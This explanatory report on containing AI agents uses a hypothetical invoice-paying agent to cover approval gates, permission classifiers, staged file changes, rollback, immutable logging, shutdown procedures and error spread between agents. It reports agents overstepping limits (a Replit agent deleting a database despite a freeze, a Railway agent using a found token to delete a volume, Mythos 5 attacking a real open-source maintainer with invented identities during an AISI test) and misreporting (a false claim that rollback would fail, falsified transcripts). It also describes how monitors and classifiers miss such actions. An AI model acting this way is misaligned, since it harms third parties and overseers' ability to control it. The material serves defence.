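A sandbox can become weaker without anyone changing it, because people keep finding flaws in the kernel, hypervisor or proxy it depends on. AI has made this search much faster. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another count reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of this year's flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

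Attackers exploit only a small share of published software flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of the year, equivalent to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports a similar pattern found by Cisco's researchers. Published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. The researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code.

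The number of exploited vulnerabilities can grow even when their share falls. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to faster attacks on flaws that vendors have already disclosed and patched, rather than to more zero-days, which attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them. This makes delays in updating more dangerous. If the invoice company updates its sandbox once a month, each fix waits about 15 days on average to be installed, and attackers can study the published patch during that time.

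It is harder to measure how many software flaws are fixed than how many are found. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in other people's software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings there on 9 November, 217 of them marked as fixed. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September.

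Those figures overstate the backlog, because some findings are duplicates and others are not real vulnerabilities. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later figure of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, or about 12%. Large vendors can also fix flaws quickly. Microsoft issued 1,415 security advisories in October, up from about 100 a month before June. But even by the higher EconoTimes count, most known flaws in open-source projects have no confirmed fix, and many sandboxes, including gVisor and Firecracker, are open source.

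Maintainers will soon have less time to fix a flaw before its details become public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the usual wait from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the others. This may speed up fixes, but if a project misses the deadline, its users will be exposed to a published flaw that they cannot patch.

The 1.4% figure covers all kinds of software and depends on which flaws attackers chose to use and whether anyone noticed, so it does not give the chance that a particular sandbox will fail. A capable agent trying to escape has reason to try the flaws in its own sandbox, including those attackers have not used. Benchmarks of how often models escape from sandboxes measure this risk more directly.

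The few components that enforce the isolation boundary matter more to a deployer than the total number of CVEs. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to prioritize vulnerabilities by evidence of exploitation, exposure and business impact as well as by severity score. For the invoice company, this makes the hypervisor, the kernel beneath it and any proxy high priorities. A moderate flaw in one of them may deserve a faster update than a severe flaw in a program that the agent cannot reach.

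## Approving consequential actions and undoing mistakes

Sandboxes and narrow credentials limit where the invoice agent can act, but it can still do harm within those limits. For example, if the company lets it release payments, it can pay the wrong amount. The company can check such actions before they run, or prepare a way to undo them.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and harm

Nobody can check every action the agent takes, so the company has to decide which ones to check. That depends on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents' actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. A compensatable action can't be undone, but another action can make up for it, as a refund makes up for a payment.

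Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a single scale from 0 to 10 for both harm and reversibility. A fully reversible change to the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a live production database scores 7, and irreversible, company-wide harm scores 10. It helps to consider harm and reversibility separately when choosing a check, because some irreversible actions are trivial and some reversible ones are dangerous.

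| Invoice agent's action | Can the company undo it? | Possible harm | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a payment | Yes, by deleting the draft | Small | None |
| Sending a standard reply | No | Small | A fixed rule on the recipient |
| Releasing a payment | Partly, if the recipient returns the money | Up to €5,000 each | A fixed rule on account and amount, then a person |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Yes, but not the payments made in the meantime | Large | Two people, one of whom phones the supplier |
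| Sending a contract to an outsider | No | Large | A fixed rule that refuses |

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They recommend sending high-impact actions to a person for approval whatever the confidence score, and letting low-impact ones run unattended if confidence is high. Ignoring the score for high-impact actions is sensible, since a model misled by an invoice may still be very confident.

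### Rules, models and people as reviewers

A fixed rule is ordinary code that allows or blocks an action, such as a check that blocks any payment to an account outside the supplier register. It is fast and always gives the same result for the same input, but it covers only the cases somebody anticipated.

A second model can judge cases that nobody wrote a rule for. It can help even if it is no more capable than the agent, because a model may judge an action differently when reviewing it than when in the middle of a task. *SEAM* (2026) tested this with harmful tasks for agents that operate software through graphical interfaces. When asked separately whether to proceed, the models usually answered "stop". When running the same tasks, they went ahead in 16% to 68% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. A separate review might have prevented those actions, although text that misled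 the agent can also mislead the reviewing model.

A person can find out things that neither model has access to, for example by phoning the supplier. But people are slow, and their attention fades.

Two-party approval applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege. It suits actions such as changing bank details, where a thief could otherwise steal money by deceiving one clerk. Two agents are a poor substitute for two people if one can instruct the other, or if both read the same fraudulent email.

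### Separating the proposal from the approval

In September 2026, Qishuai Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a design that divides an agent's work among four roles:

- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. If nobody answers, the gate refuses.
- The executor, which alone has the necessary privileges, checks the approval again and runs the action.
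- The auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The gate is deterministic code with 17 rules, and the whole implementation has 1,635 lines, so a reviewer can read all of it. The gate, its rules and the log are outside the area the agent can write to. The planner can submit an action as a structured record, with an operation from a fixed list and the exact files it affects, so the gate doesn't have to work out what a text command would do.

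Each approval works only once and only for the exact action the gate examined. The gate calculates a short fingerprint, called a digest, of the file that will run. The digest changes if any part of the file does, so the executor recalculates it just before running the file and refuses if the two digests differ. For the invoice agent, an approval to pay €600 to supplier 118 could not be used to pay €4,900, or to pay €600 twice.

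Jing added both protections after tests showed they were needed. An early version checked only the description of an action, and in two of seven tests a file altered after approval deleted a decoy. Another version accepted approvals that had already been used. Reviewing the design on paper had not revealed either flaw.

The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal operations, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 that disguise a dangerous action, 31 that tamper with an action or its approval, and 32 in which part of the system is broken. Jing compared eight variants of the system. The main measure, effective attack success, is the share of disguised actions that a variant permitted, excluding five that could never have run. This share was 98.3% when the agent's commands ran directly, 43.6% with a gate that checked the text of commands, and 30.8% with all four roles. Adding an operating-system sandbox reduced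 it to 7.7%, or 9 of 117.

The sandbox therefore contributed a large part of the final result, and a company that installed only the four roles should expect less protection. A separate rate of wrongly allowed actions was still 23.0% in the final variant, so the 7.7% is not the chance that any dangerous action gets through. Both figures count every request for human approval as granted, so an attentive person would improve on them.

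### Disagreement when the cases were run again

For the final variant, Jing calculated most results from a model of the sandbox's behavior instead of running every case. To check the model, he ran 94 of the disguised actions in the real sandbox. Of these, 66 gave a usable result, and five of those 66 took effect (7.6%), almost the same as the calculated 7.7%.

Five of the 94 actions took effect, the same number the calculation had predicted, but none of them was an action it had predicted would do so. Three of the five deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and leftover files from the agent made the result of a fourth unclear. The fifth deleted a file outside the workspace, on a part of the disk where the sandbox restricted writing but not deletion. The calculation had assumed that a sandbox that blocks writing to a file also blocks deleting it.

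Jing ran 88 of the actions both with and without the sandbox, a more direct comparison that gives better evidence that the sandbox works. It stopped 45 actions that ran without it, and no action ran only with it. But a deployer would have to run the attacks in the actual deployment to learn which remain possible.

### The cost of false denials

The final variant also refused 6 of the 54 normal operations, a false-denial rate of 11.1%. The calculation gave 11 refusals, but five of these were file reads, which the real sandbox permits. If the same rate applied to the invoice agent and each invoice needed one gated action, the company would wrongly stop about 56 of its 500 payments a day. At five minutes each, sorting them out would take a clerk more than four and a half hours.

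Because the rate comes from only 54 cases, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.2% to 22.2%, or 26 to 111 invoices a day. The rate also may not apply to invoices at all. The benchmark consists of file operations and commands on one Windows computer, and all of its false denials arose because the sandbox blocked work in folders that the gate allowed, a mismatch that an administrator could probably correct. Invoices are also much more alike than the benchmark's tasks, so a single rule might stop nearly all of them or almost none, depending on how well it is written. The company can measure its own rate by running the gate on last month's invoices before connecting it to the payment system.

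### How well people review agents' actions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with roughly 93% in its earlier findings. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read a plan more closely than one of many requests to run a command.

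Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing which behaviour was being measured. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but that doesn't explain why they caught fewer commands later in the session. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing the prompts.

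Better approval prompts can help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied harm that isn't visible in any single step. In their example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

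The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the approval screen displayed.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
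| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organising it is less certain, since the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points with a 95% interval that includes zero. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half the requests in the study were unsafe. A clerk who sees one bad payment a month has less reason to be suspicious. Reviewing 500 payments a day at 33 seconds each would take the clerk about 4.6 hours.

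*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference, and recommends making it clearer what an action will do and whether it can be undone. Sending the clerk fewer payments would also help the invoice company. If a fixed rule releases payments that match the register and the contract price, the clerk can spend several minutes on each of the rest.

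### Automated reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that judges each action. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have blocked 89.6%. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

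Independent tests have been less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* cites Anthropic's earlier finding that the classifier missed 17% of the actions it should have blocked in real use. The paper's own test, on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the limits were not, found a much higher miss rate, partly because the classifier did not check some file edits.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a likely reason for the difference. They tested the automated checkers in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as restarting services and deleting old files. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 10% to 37% of the authorised ones. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment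 files. The benchmark allowed it to delete only that user's own files, but the request didn't say so, and a checker let it delete a colleague's files.

Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. The researchers then added a sentence to each request naming the environment, owner and component it covered, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

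| Checker | Unauthorised actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

A stronger model did not have the same effect. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more unauthorised actions with a stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block. It therefore also blocked many more legitimate actions. When the agents themselves received the extra sentence and repeated the tasks, none of them proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs.

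A checker arguably shouldn't be blamed for missing violations of rules it never received, and an outside person would have missed many of these cases too. The 89% measures the ability to recognise commands that are dangerous in almost any setting, while the 54% to 93% measures the ability to guess limits the user left unstated. Most of the errors the invoice agent could make involve unstated limits. A payment of €4,900 isn't suspicious in itself, so an automated reviewer needs the contract price and the rule that the company pays each invoice only once.

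### Staged changes

Some bad actions will pass every check, so the company also needs ways to reverse them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the data, and another 29% involved damage that took substantial work to repair. People are more likely to report serious damage than minor problems, so these percentages don't represent agent mistakes in general.

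Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that stages an agent's changes. The agent works as if it had changed the files, but the originals stay as they were until the user accepts the changes. The agent cannot accept them itself. After each command, YoloFS also gives the agent a list of what changed and lets it return to an earlier state.

One test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for a normal part of the task, but the user could still reject the changes. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten of the 11 tasks. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS required fewer than half as many user decisions as Claude Code alone, and 99% of the tasks succeeded.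 The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to notice. In a large project, the user would face a long list of changes at the end and be tempted to accept them all.

### Transactions and repeated payments

A transaction groups several steps so that either all of them take effect or none does. *Cordon* (2026) applies this to agents' tool calls and, in 15 trials, rolled back a failed sequence in a median of 4.17 milliseconds. If a step has already affected another system, the transaction has to compensate for that effect. *Atomix* (2026) tested a system that does this on 30 retail tasks, with faults injected at a rate of 30%. The system finished 57% of the tasks without leftover or duplicate effects, compared with 0% to 7% for six alternatives.

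Sometimes an agent doesn't know whether there is anything to undo, because it lost its connection before the payment system confirmed a payment. Sah and colleagues simulated this in 12 business tasks and found that simple retrying duplicated an effect in 53% of trials. An idempotency key, a unique label for each intended action, lets the receiving system recognise a repeat. The keys removed the duplicates in the two payment tasks, but across all 12 tasks the rate fell only to 45%, because most of the receiving systems ignored them. The main tests used two small open models, but a stronger model also wouldn't know whether an unconfirmed action had gone through. The invoice company should therefore check whether its payment system refuses a second payment with the same key.

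*POLAR* (2026) suggests working out the recovery steps before an action runs, so that a reviewer can inspect them along with the request. For example, a clerk reviewing a payment may check the account number again after seeing that the only way to recover the money is to ask whoever received it to send it back.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent then wrongly said that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

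The freeze was an instruction to the model, and nothing else enforced it. The production database was unprotected because it was not separate from the development database, where an agent can experiment. Replit began separating the two within days. It now offers different recovery methods for each, and Replit's *Data recovery* says that customers on the Core plan can restore the production database to any point in the past seven days.

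The second deletion happened in April 2026 at a customer of Railway, a cloud hosting company. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account. The customer's agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the volume (the storage unit) that held the production database. Three protections were missing:

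- The token gave access to the customer's entire account, although Railway also offered narrower ones.
- Deletions through Railway's website took effect after 48 hours, but those through its programming interface were immediate.
- The same command also deleted the volume's backups, or at least made them look unavailable to the customer.

Railway recovered all the data. It now delays deletions made through either route by 48 hours, and it also delays the deletion of backups. Before this change, customers could not count on recovery. Another customer lost a volume through the same interface on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

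Both cases show why the agent's credentials must not be able to delete the backups. Railway still warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and advises customers to export separate copies. A less technical case from November 2026 had a better outcome. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes how Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes when asked to renumber pages. The professor got them back because Dropbox, the file-storage service, kept old versions that Claude could not reach.

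A backup restores only the company's own records. If the invoice company restores last night's payment database, the records of today's payments disappear but the money has still left the account. An agent working from the restored records could pay the same invoices again, so someone must compare those records with the bank's before the agent resumes.

### Why disclosed data cannot be recalled

A disclosure is harder to undo than a deletion. One surviving copy is enough to restore a deleted file, but undoing a disclosure would require destroying every copy, including those on computers the company doesn't control. There is no way to check that recipients have destroyed their copies, and they may remember information such as a price anyway. Zhong and colleagues note that an agent also cannot forget a secret it has read, so YoloFS stages changes to files but asks the user before the agent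 reads a sensitive one.

A company can revoke a leaked credential to prevent further use, but it cannot do the same for a supplier's prices or an employee's salary. It can stop an email only while holding it in an outbox, so it has to check the contents and recipient before sending.

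## Detecting a failure and stopping the agent

The invoice company cannot recall a contract that its agent has sent to the wrong supplier, but it can stop the agent before it sends another. To do that, someone has to notice the problem, have the authority to stop the work, and know everything that needs to be switched off.

### Recording actions outside the agent's reach

The harness usually keeps a transcript of what the model read and which tools it called. If the agent can write to where the transcript is stored, investigators cannot rely on the transcript. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR found 7% of the transcripts it examined to be falsified.

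Help Net Security reports that specialists from Amazon and the SANS Institute recommend sending every prompt, tool call and response to immutable storage, where nobody can change or delete an entry. The services the agent uses also keep records, which the company can compare with the transcript. If the transcript shows 500 payments and the bank's records show 503, the company has a problem it would have missed by checking only the transcript.

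These logs contain the same prices and contracts that the narrow grants were meant to protect, so they need access rules too. The agent should be able to add entries but not read them back.

Complete logs also help operators find failures they missed at first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January 2026 incident that the company found only in August, in stored transcripts.

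### Recognising a problem

Fixed rules can catch some failures, such as a second payment for the same invoice or a connection to an unapproved site. Others show up only as a departure from normal behaviour. An agent that usually opens one contract per invoice but then opens 40 may have permission to read them all, but somebody should find out why.

To spot such departures, the company has to know how its agents normally behave. Systems designed to monitor people are a poor substitute because they can flag a coding agent as an intruder when it starts many processes at once. The specialists recommend collecting at least 30 days of data, starting with the riskiest agents, before tuning the detection rules. But Help Net Security points out that the riskiest agents are running during that month. The invoice company could limit its agent to preparing drafts until the rules are ready.

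Some monitors also examine the reasoning that a model writes before it acts.

### Deciding who may stop the agent, and what to stop

Before anything goes wrong, the company should decide who may stop the agent. Any clerk on duty should be able to pause it, because an unnecessary pause does little harm compared with a morning of wrong payments. Fewer people should be able to restart it.

Telling the agent to stop is not enough, as Replit's customer discovered when the agent ignored his freeze. The company has to act on the systems around the agent:

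1. Revoke its credentials and end its open sessions, so that services refuse its requests.
2. Halt its processes, including any other agents it has started.
3. Cut its machines off from the network without erasing them, since investigators will need what is on them.
4. Check what it has left on other systems.

Revoking credentials comes first because halting the agent's process does not disable copies of its token elsewhere. Ending its sessions also matters because a service that checked the token only at login may keep accepting requests after the company revokes it. A prepared script can take several of these steps together. Help Net Security describes guidance for acting on four layers at once: revoking credentials and suspending sessions, blocking egress, disabling tools and freezing the agent's state, and restricting data access while increasing logging.

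The last step takes the longest, because an agent can leave behind things that keep working without it.

| Left behind by the invoice agent | What can still happen | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A token copied into a file or passed to another agent | Whoever holds it can log in until it expires | Revoke it at the service that issued it |
| A scheduled job, which is a program set to run later | The work starts again overnight | Delete the job from the server |
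| A payment dated for tomorrow | The money leaves the account after the agent has stopped | Cancel it at the bank |
| A forwarding rule in the inbox | Copies of new mail keep going to an outsider | Delete the rule on the mail server |
| An account with an outside service | Company data stays there, and others may use the account | Ask the service to close it |

The company can deal with the first four itself if it knows about them. Dealing with the last depends on another organisation, which may take days to respond.

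*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, recommends using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly and testing emergency shutdown procedures. The guidance covers test environments, but its advice applies equally well to live deployments, such as an agent that pays invoices. A rehearsal may reveal, for example, that only one administrator can revoke the agent's bank token, so nobody can do it when that person is away.

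### Why an agent's speed matters

Time to detect runs from the first harmful action until a person or a monitor recognises the problem. Time to contain runs from then until neither the agent nor anything it left behind can cause further effects. The number of actions in between is roughly:

actions = actions per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to contain)

Suppose a human intruder with access to the payment system needs five minutes to prepare and release each payment. The invoice agent normally handles about one invoice a minute, but a hijacked agent does not have to wait for invoices and might release a payment every second. The table shows the possible loss if each payment is at the €5,000 limit and nothing restricts the total. The speeds are illustrative assumptions.

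| Time to detect and contain | Human intruder | Agent at its normal pace | Agent at one payment a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | €60,000 | €300,000 | €18 million |
| Five minutes | €5,000 | €25,000 | €1.5 million |
| 12 seconds | At most one payment | At most one payment | €60,000 |

A security team that needs an hour to stop the human intruder would have to stop the fast agent within 12 seconds to keep the loss the same. Nobody can read an alert, judge it and revoke a token in that time. The specialists propose measuring "attack surface minutes", which is how long a vulnerability stays exploitable before controls contain it. Help Net Security remarks that agents act in milliseconds, so a measure in minutes reflects how far containment lags behind them.

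Limits that apply before anyone notices a problem can make up for some of this. With a shared limit of €300,000 a day, the fast agent would have to stop after one minute. The payment system could also accept no more than two payments a minute, about twice what the agent needs. The agent would then take half an hour to reach the limit, which would give a person a realistic chance to intervene.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

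In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to stop agents that were acting against real people during a test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, in which agents had to break into simulated networks and find a protected piece of data. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models to compare an existing network with a new one.

It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. It also turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. OpenAI (2026) adds that the task prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

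In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs, but about nine runs per model is too few to show that they never would.

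In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. It invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer and sent messages to real people. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent briefly had access to that environment. The diagram's timeline covers 34.5 hours.

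#### Detection and containment

The activity began on Saturday 25 July. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's actions, and soon found the malicious code it had submitted.

Within about an hour of the alert, AISI stopped all related evaluations, disabled internal access to the most capable models and isolated the machines. Staff then searched the remaining runs for anything similar, using automated scans and expert review.

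Containment took an hour, which is good, but detection took more than two days. Isolating the machines within a minute of the alert would have shortened the activity by only about 2%. Monitoring built for the evaluation could have saved far more time, and AISI says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

The hour also covers only AISI's own machines. One agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Ending that agent's process would not have removed the token. AISI had to work with the code-hosting service GitHub to remove what remained there and notify the users the agents had contacted.

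#### Causes and caveats

No agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. The virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI had left internet access open. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the internet access and the missing filters.

The tasks were also difficult, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the permitted scope, but agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the published prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules instead of breaking them. If he is right, a monitor that checked only for violations of the prompt would have missed much of the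 activity.

AISI saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, and says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The models were not publicly available in the configurations it tested. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

In August, AISI was also unsure whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 then usually answered correctly when asked whether an attack would harm someone real, but it continued the attack in every run the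 researchers observed.

The researchers next added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Such an instruction would normally come from the user or the developer, and the model might give it more weight if it did. Even so, an instruction that fails 12% of the time is no substitute for revoking a credential. Five of the other six models in the comparison also frequently attacked, despite stating when asked that attacking would cause real harm.

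#### What AISI changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It promised to control internet access more tightly and require a reason for granting it, to monitor evaluations as they ran, and to design them on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit. It also planned to check that each task had a permitted solution and to search past evaluations for similar behaviour.

By 1 October AISI had made the three main changes and could resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. It has also given METR access to the transcripts for an independent review.

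### Automatic shutdown or a human decision

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that monitoring can trigger either automated safeguards or human review. The guidance reported by Help Net Security favours circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. The reasoning is that an agent will not stop and reconsider when it sees a warning, as a person might.

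The drawback of stopping the agent automatically is that some alarms are false. Suppose a monitor checks each of the invoice agent's 3,000 daily tool calls and wrongly flags one in 1,000. That makes three false alarms a day, or 750 in a year of 250 working days. If each one stops the agent for half an hour and costs €200 in delayed work, the company loses €150,000 a year. This is worthwhile if the breaker prevents one loss of €300,000 a year, but not if the monitor is wrong three times as often, because the false alarms would then cost €450,000.

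Sending every alarm to a person avoids stopping the agent for false alarms, but after a few hundred of them the person may well dismiss a real one. If nobody is on duty, an alarm at two in the morning could also wait until nine while the agent keeps working.

A narrower automatic stop is just as fast but disrupts less work. When the monitor flags a call, the harness could set aside that invoice and carry on with the others. If a clerk needs ten minutes to check each flagged invoice, three false alarms take half an hour of the clerk's time and almost none of the agent's. Several alarms within a few minutes, or any attempt to use a credential the agent should not have, would justify suspending the whole agent.

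The right choice also depends on what the agent can do while someone decides. If it can only prepare drafts, a clerk can take an hour to review an alarm about a payment, because no money moves in the meantime. If it can release payments or send mail freely, the stop has to be automatic. Stopping an agent abruptly can be dangerous, for instance if it controls machinery. In such cases the company needs a safe state that ordinary software can maintain without the agent.

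A sudden stop can also interrupt a payment, so someone should check the company's records against the bank's before restarting the agent. The agent should then start with new credentials and an empty context, since the old context may contain the text that misled it.

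## Keeping one failure from spreading across agents and organisations

Stopping the invoice agent ends one failure in one company. If ten agents share the work, or thousands of companies run the same product, the failure may already have reached agents that nobody thought to stop. It can spread by five routes:

- Messages between agents. The agent that reads invoices wrongly reports that a contract allows a price increase, and the payment agent relies on the report.
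- Shared memory. One agent saves a false note that supplier 118 no longer needs a contract check, and every later session reads it.
- Shared credentials. A thief who steals a token that ten agents use can do whatever any of them can.
- Common tools and packages. A faulty update to a spreadsheet reader changes the amounts in every agent that installs it.
- A common model or provider. Agents at many companies make the same mistake, or stop working at the same moment.

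Messages and shared memory spread a failure only if other agents accept what they read. Jing and colleagues note that shared memory also makes a failure much harder to roll back. The other routes need no communication, so two companies with no contact can fail together. Agents can also create routes nobody planned, such as the message board they improvised in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

### How a false claim spreads between agents

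In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one outdated statement about a data source in the first agent's instructions and counted how many other agents relied on it. They tested six frameworks for running several agents together. In five of them, every agent had adopted the error by the end, even in some set-ups where one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

The speed at which the error spread depended on the shape of the network. In a chain, where each agent passes its work to the next, the error advanced one step at a time. In a star, where a supervisor directs the workers, it spread to every agent once the supervisor had adopted it. In a mesh, where agents broadcast to each other, it reached nearly all of them within three rounds.

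The researchers' model of this process resembles a model of an epidemic. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts a claim after reading it in one colleague's message. If *k* colleagues repeat the claim, the chance of adopting it in that round is:

1 − (1 − β)^*k*

The best-fitting value of β for the mesh was 0.37. At that value, an agent adopts the claim 37% of the time after reading it once and 75% of the time after reading it from three colleagues. The formula counts the three messages as separate evidence, although all three may come from the same mistake.

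As a rough threshold, the model also suggests that a claim tends to spread at first if β × ρ is greater than δ, where δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round and ρ measures how densely the agents read each other's messages. If *n* agents all read one another, ρ is *n* − 1. For five such agents with the fitted β, β × ρ is 1.48. Since δ cannot exceed 1, even the highest drop rate would not prevent the early spread, and the company would have to remove connections or check messages. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction. It also fails for strictly one-way chains, where ρ is zero but an error can still reach the last agent.

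In both star frameworks, an error that started with the supervisor reached all the agents, while one that started with a worker reached only 9.7% of them in one framework and 15.9% in the other. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) similarly found that false claims spread most in networks with a few highly connected agents, and least in rings, where each agent exchanges messages only with its neighbours.

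A supervisor agent can also stop errors if it checks the work it receives. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and their results were combined unchecked, but only 4.4-fold when a supervisor coordinated the agents. A supervisor that filters its workers' errors can still spread its own, so an invoice company that uses one should keep outside text away from it and concentrate its checks there.

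The company may not need several agents. In the same comparison, using several agents improved performance by up to 80.8% on financial analysis that divides easily into parts, but reduced it by up to 70.0% on planning tasks whose steps depend on each other. Giving each invoice its own agent, with no messages between agents, removes this route.

### Screening messages

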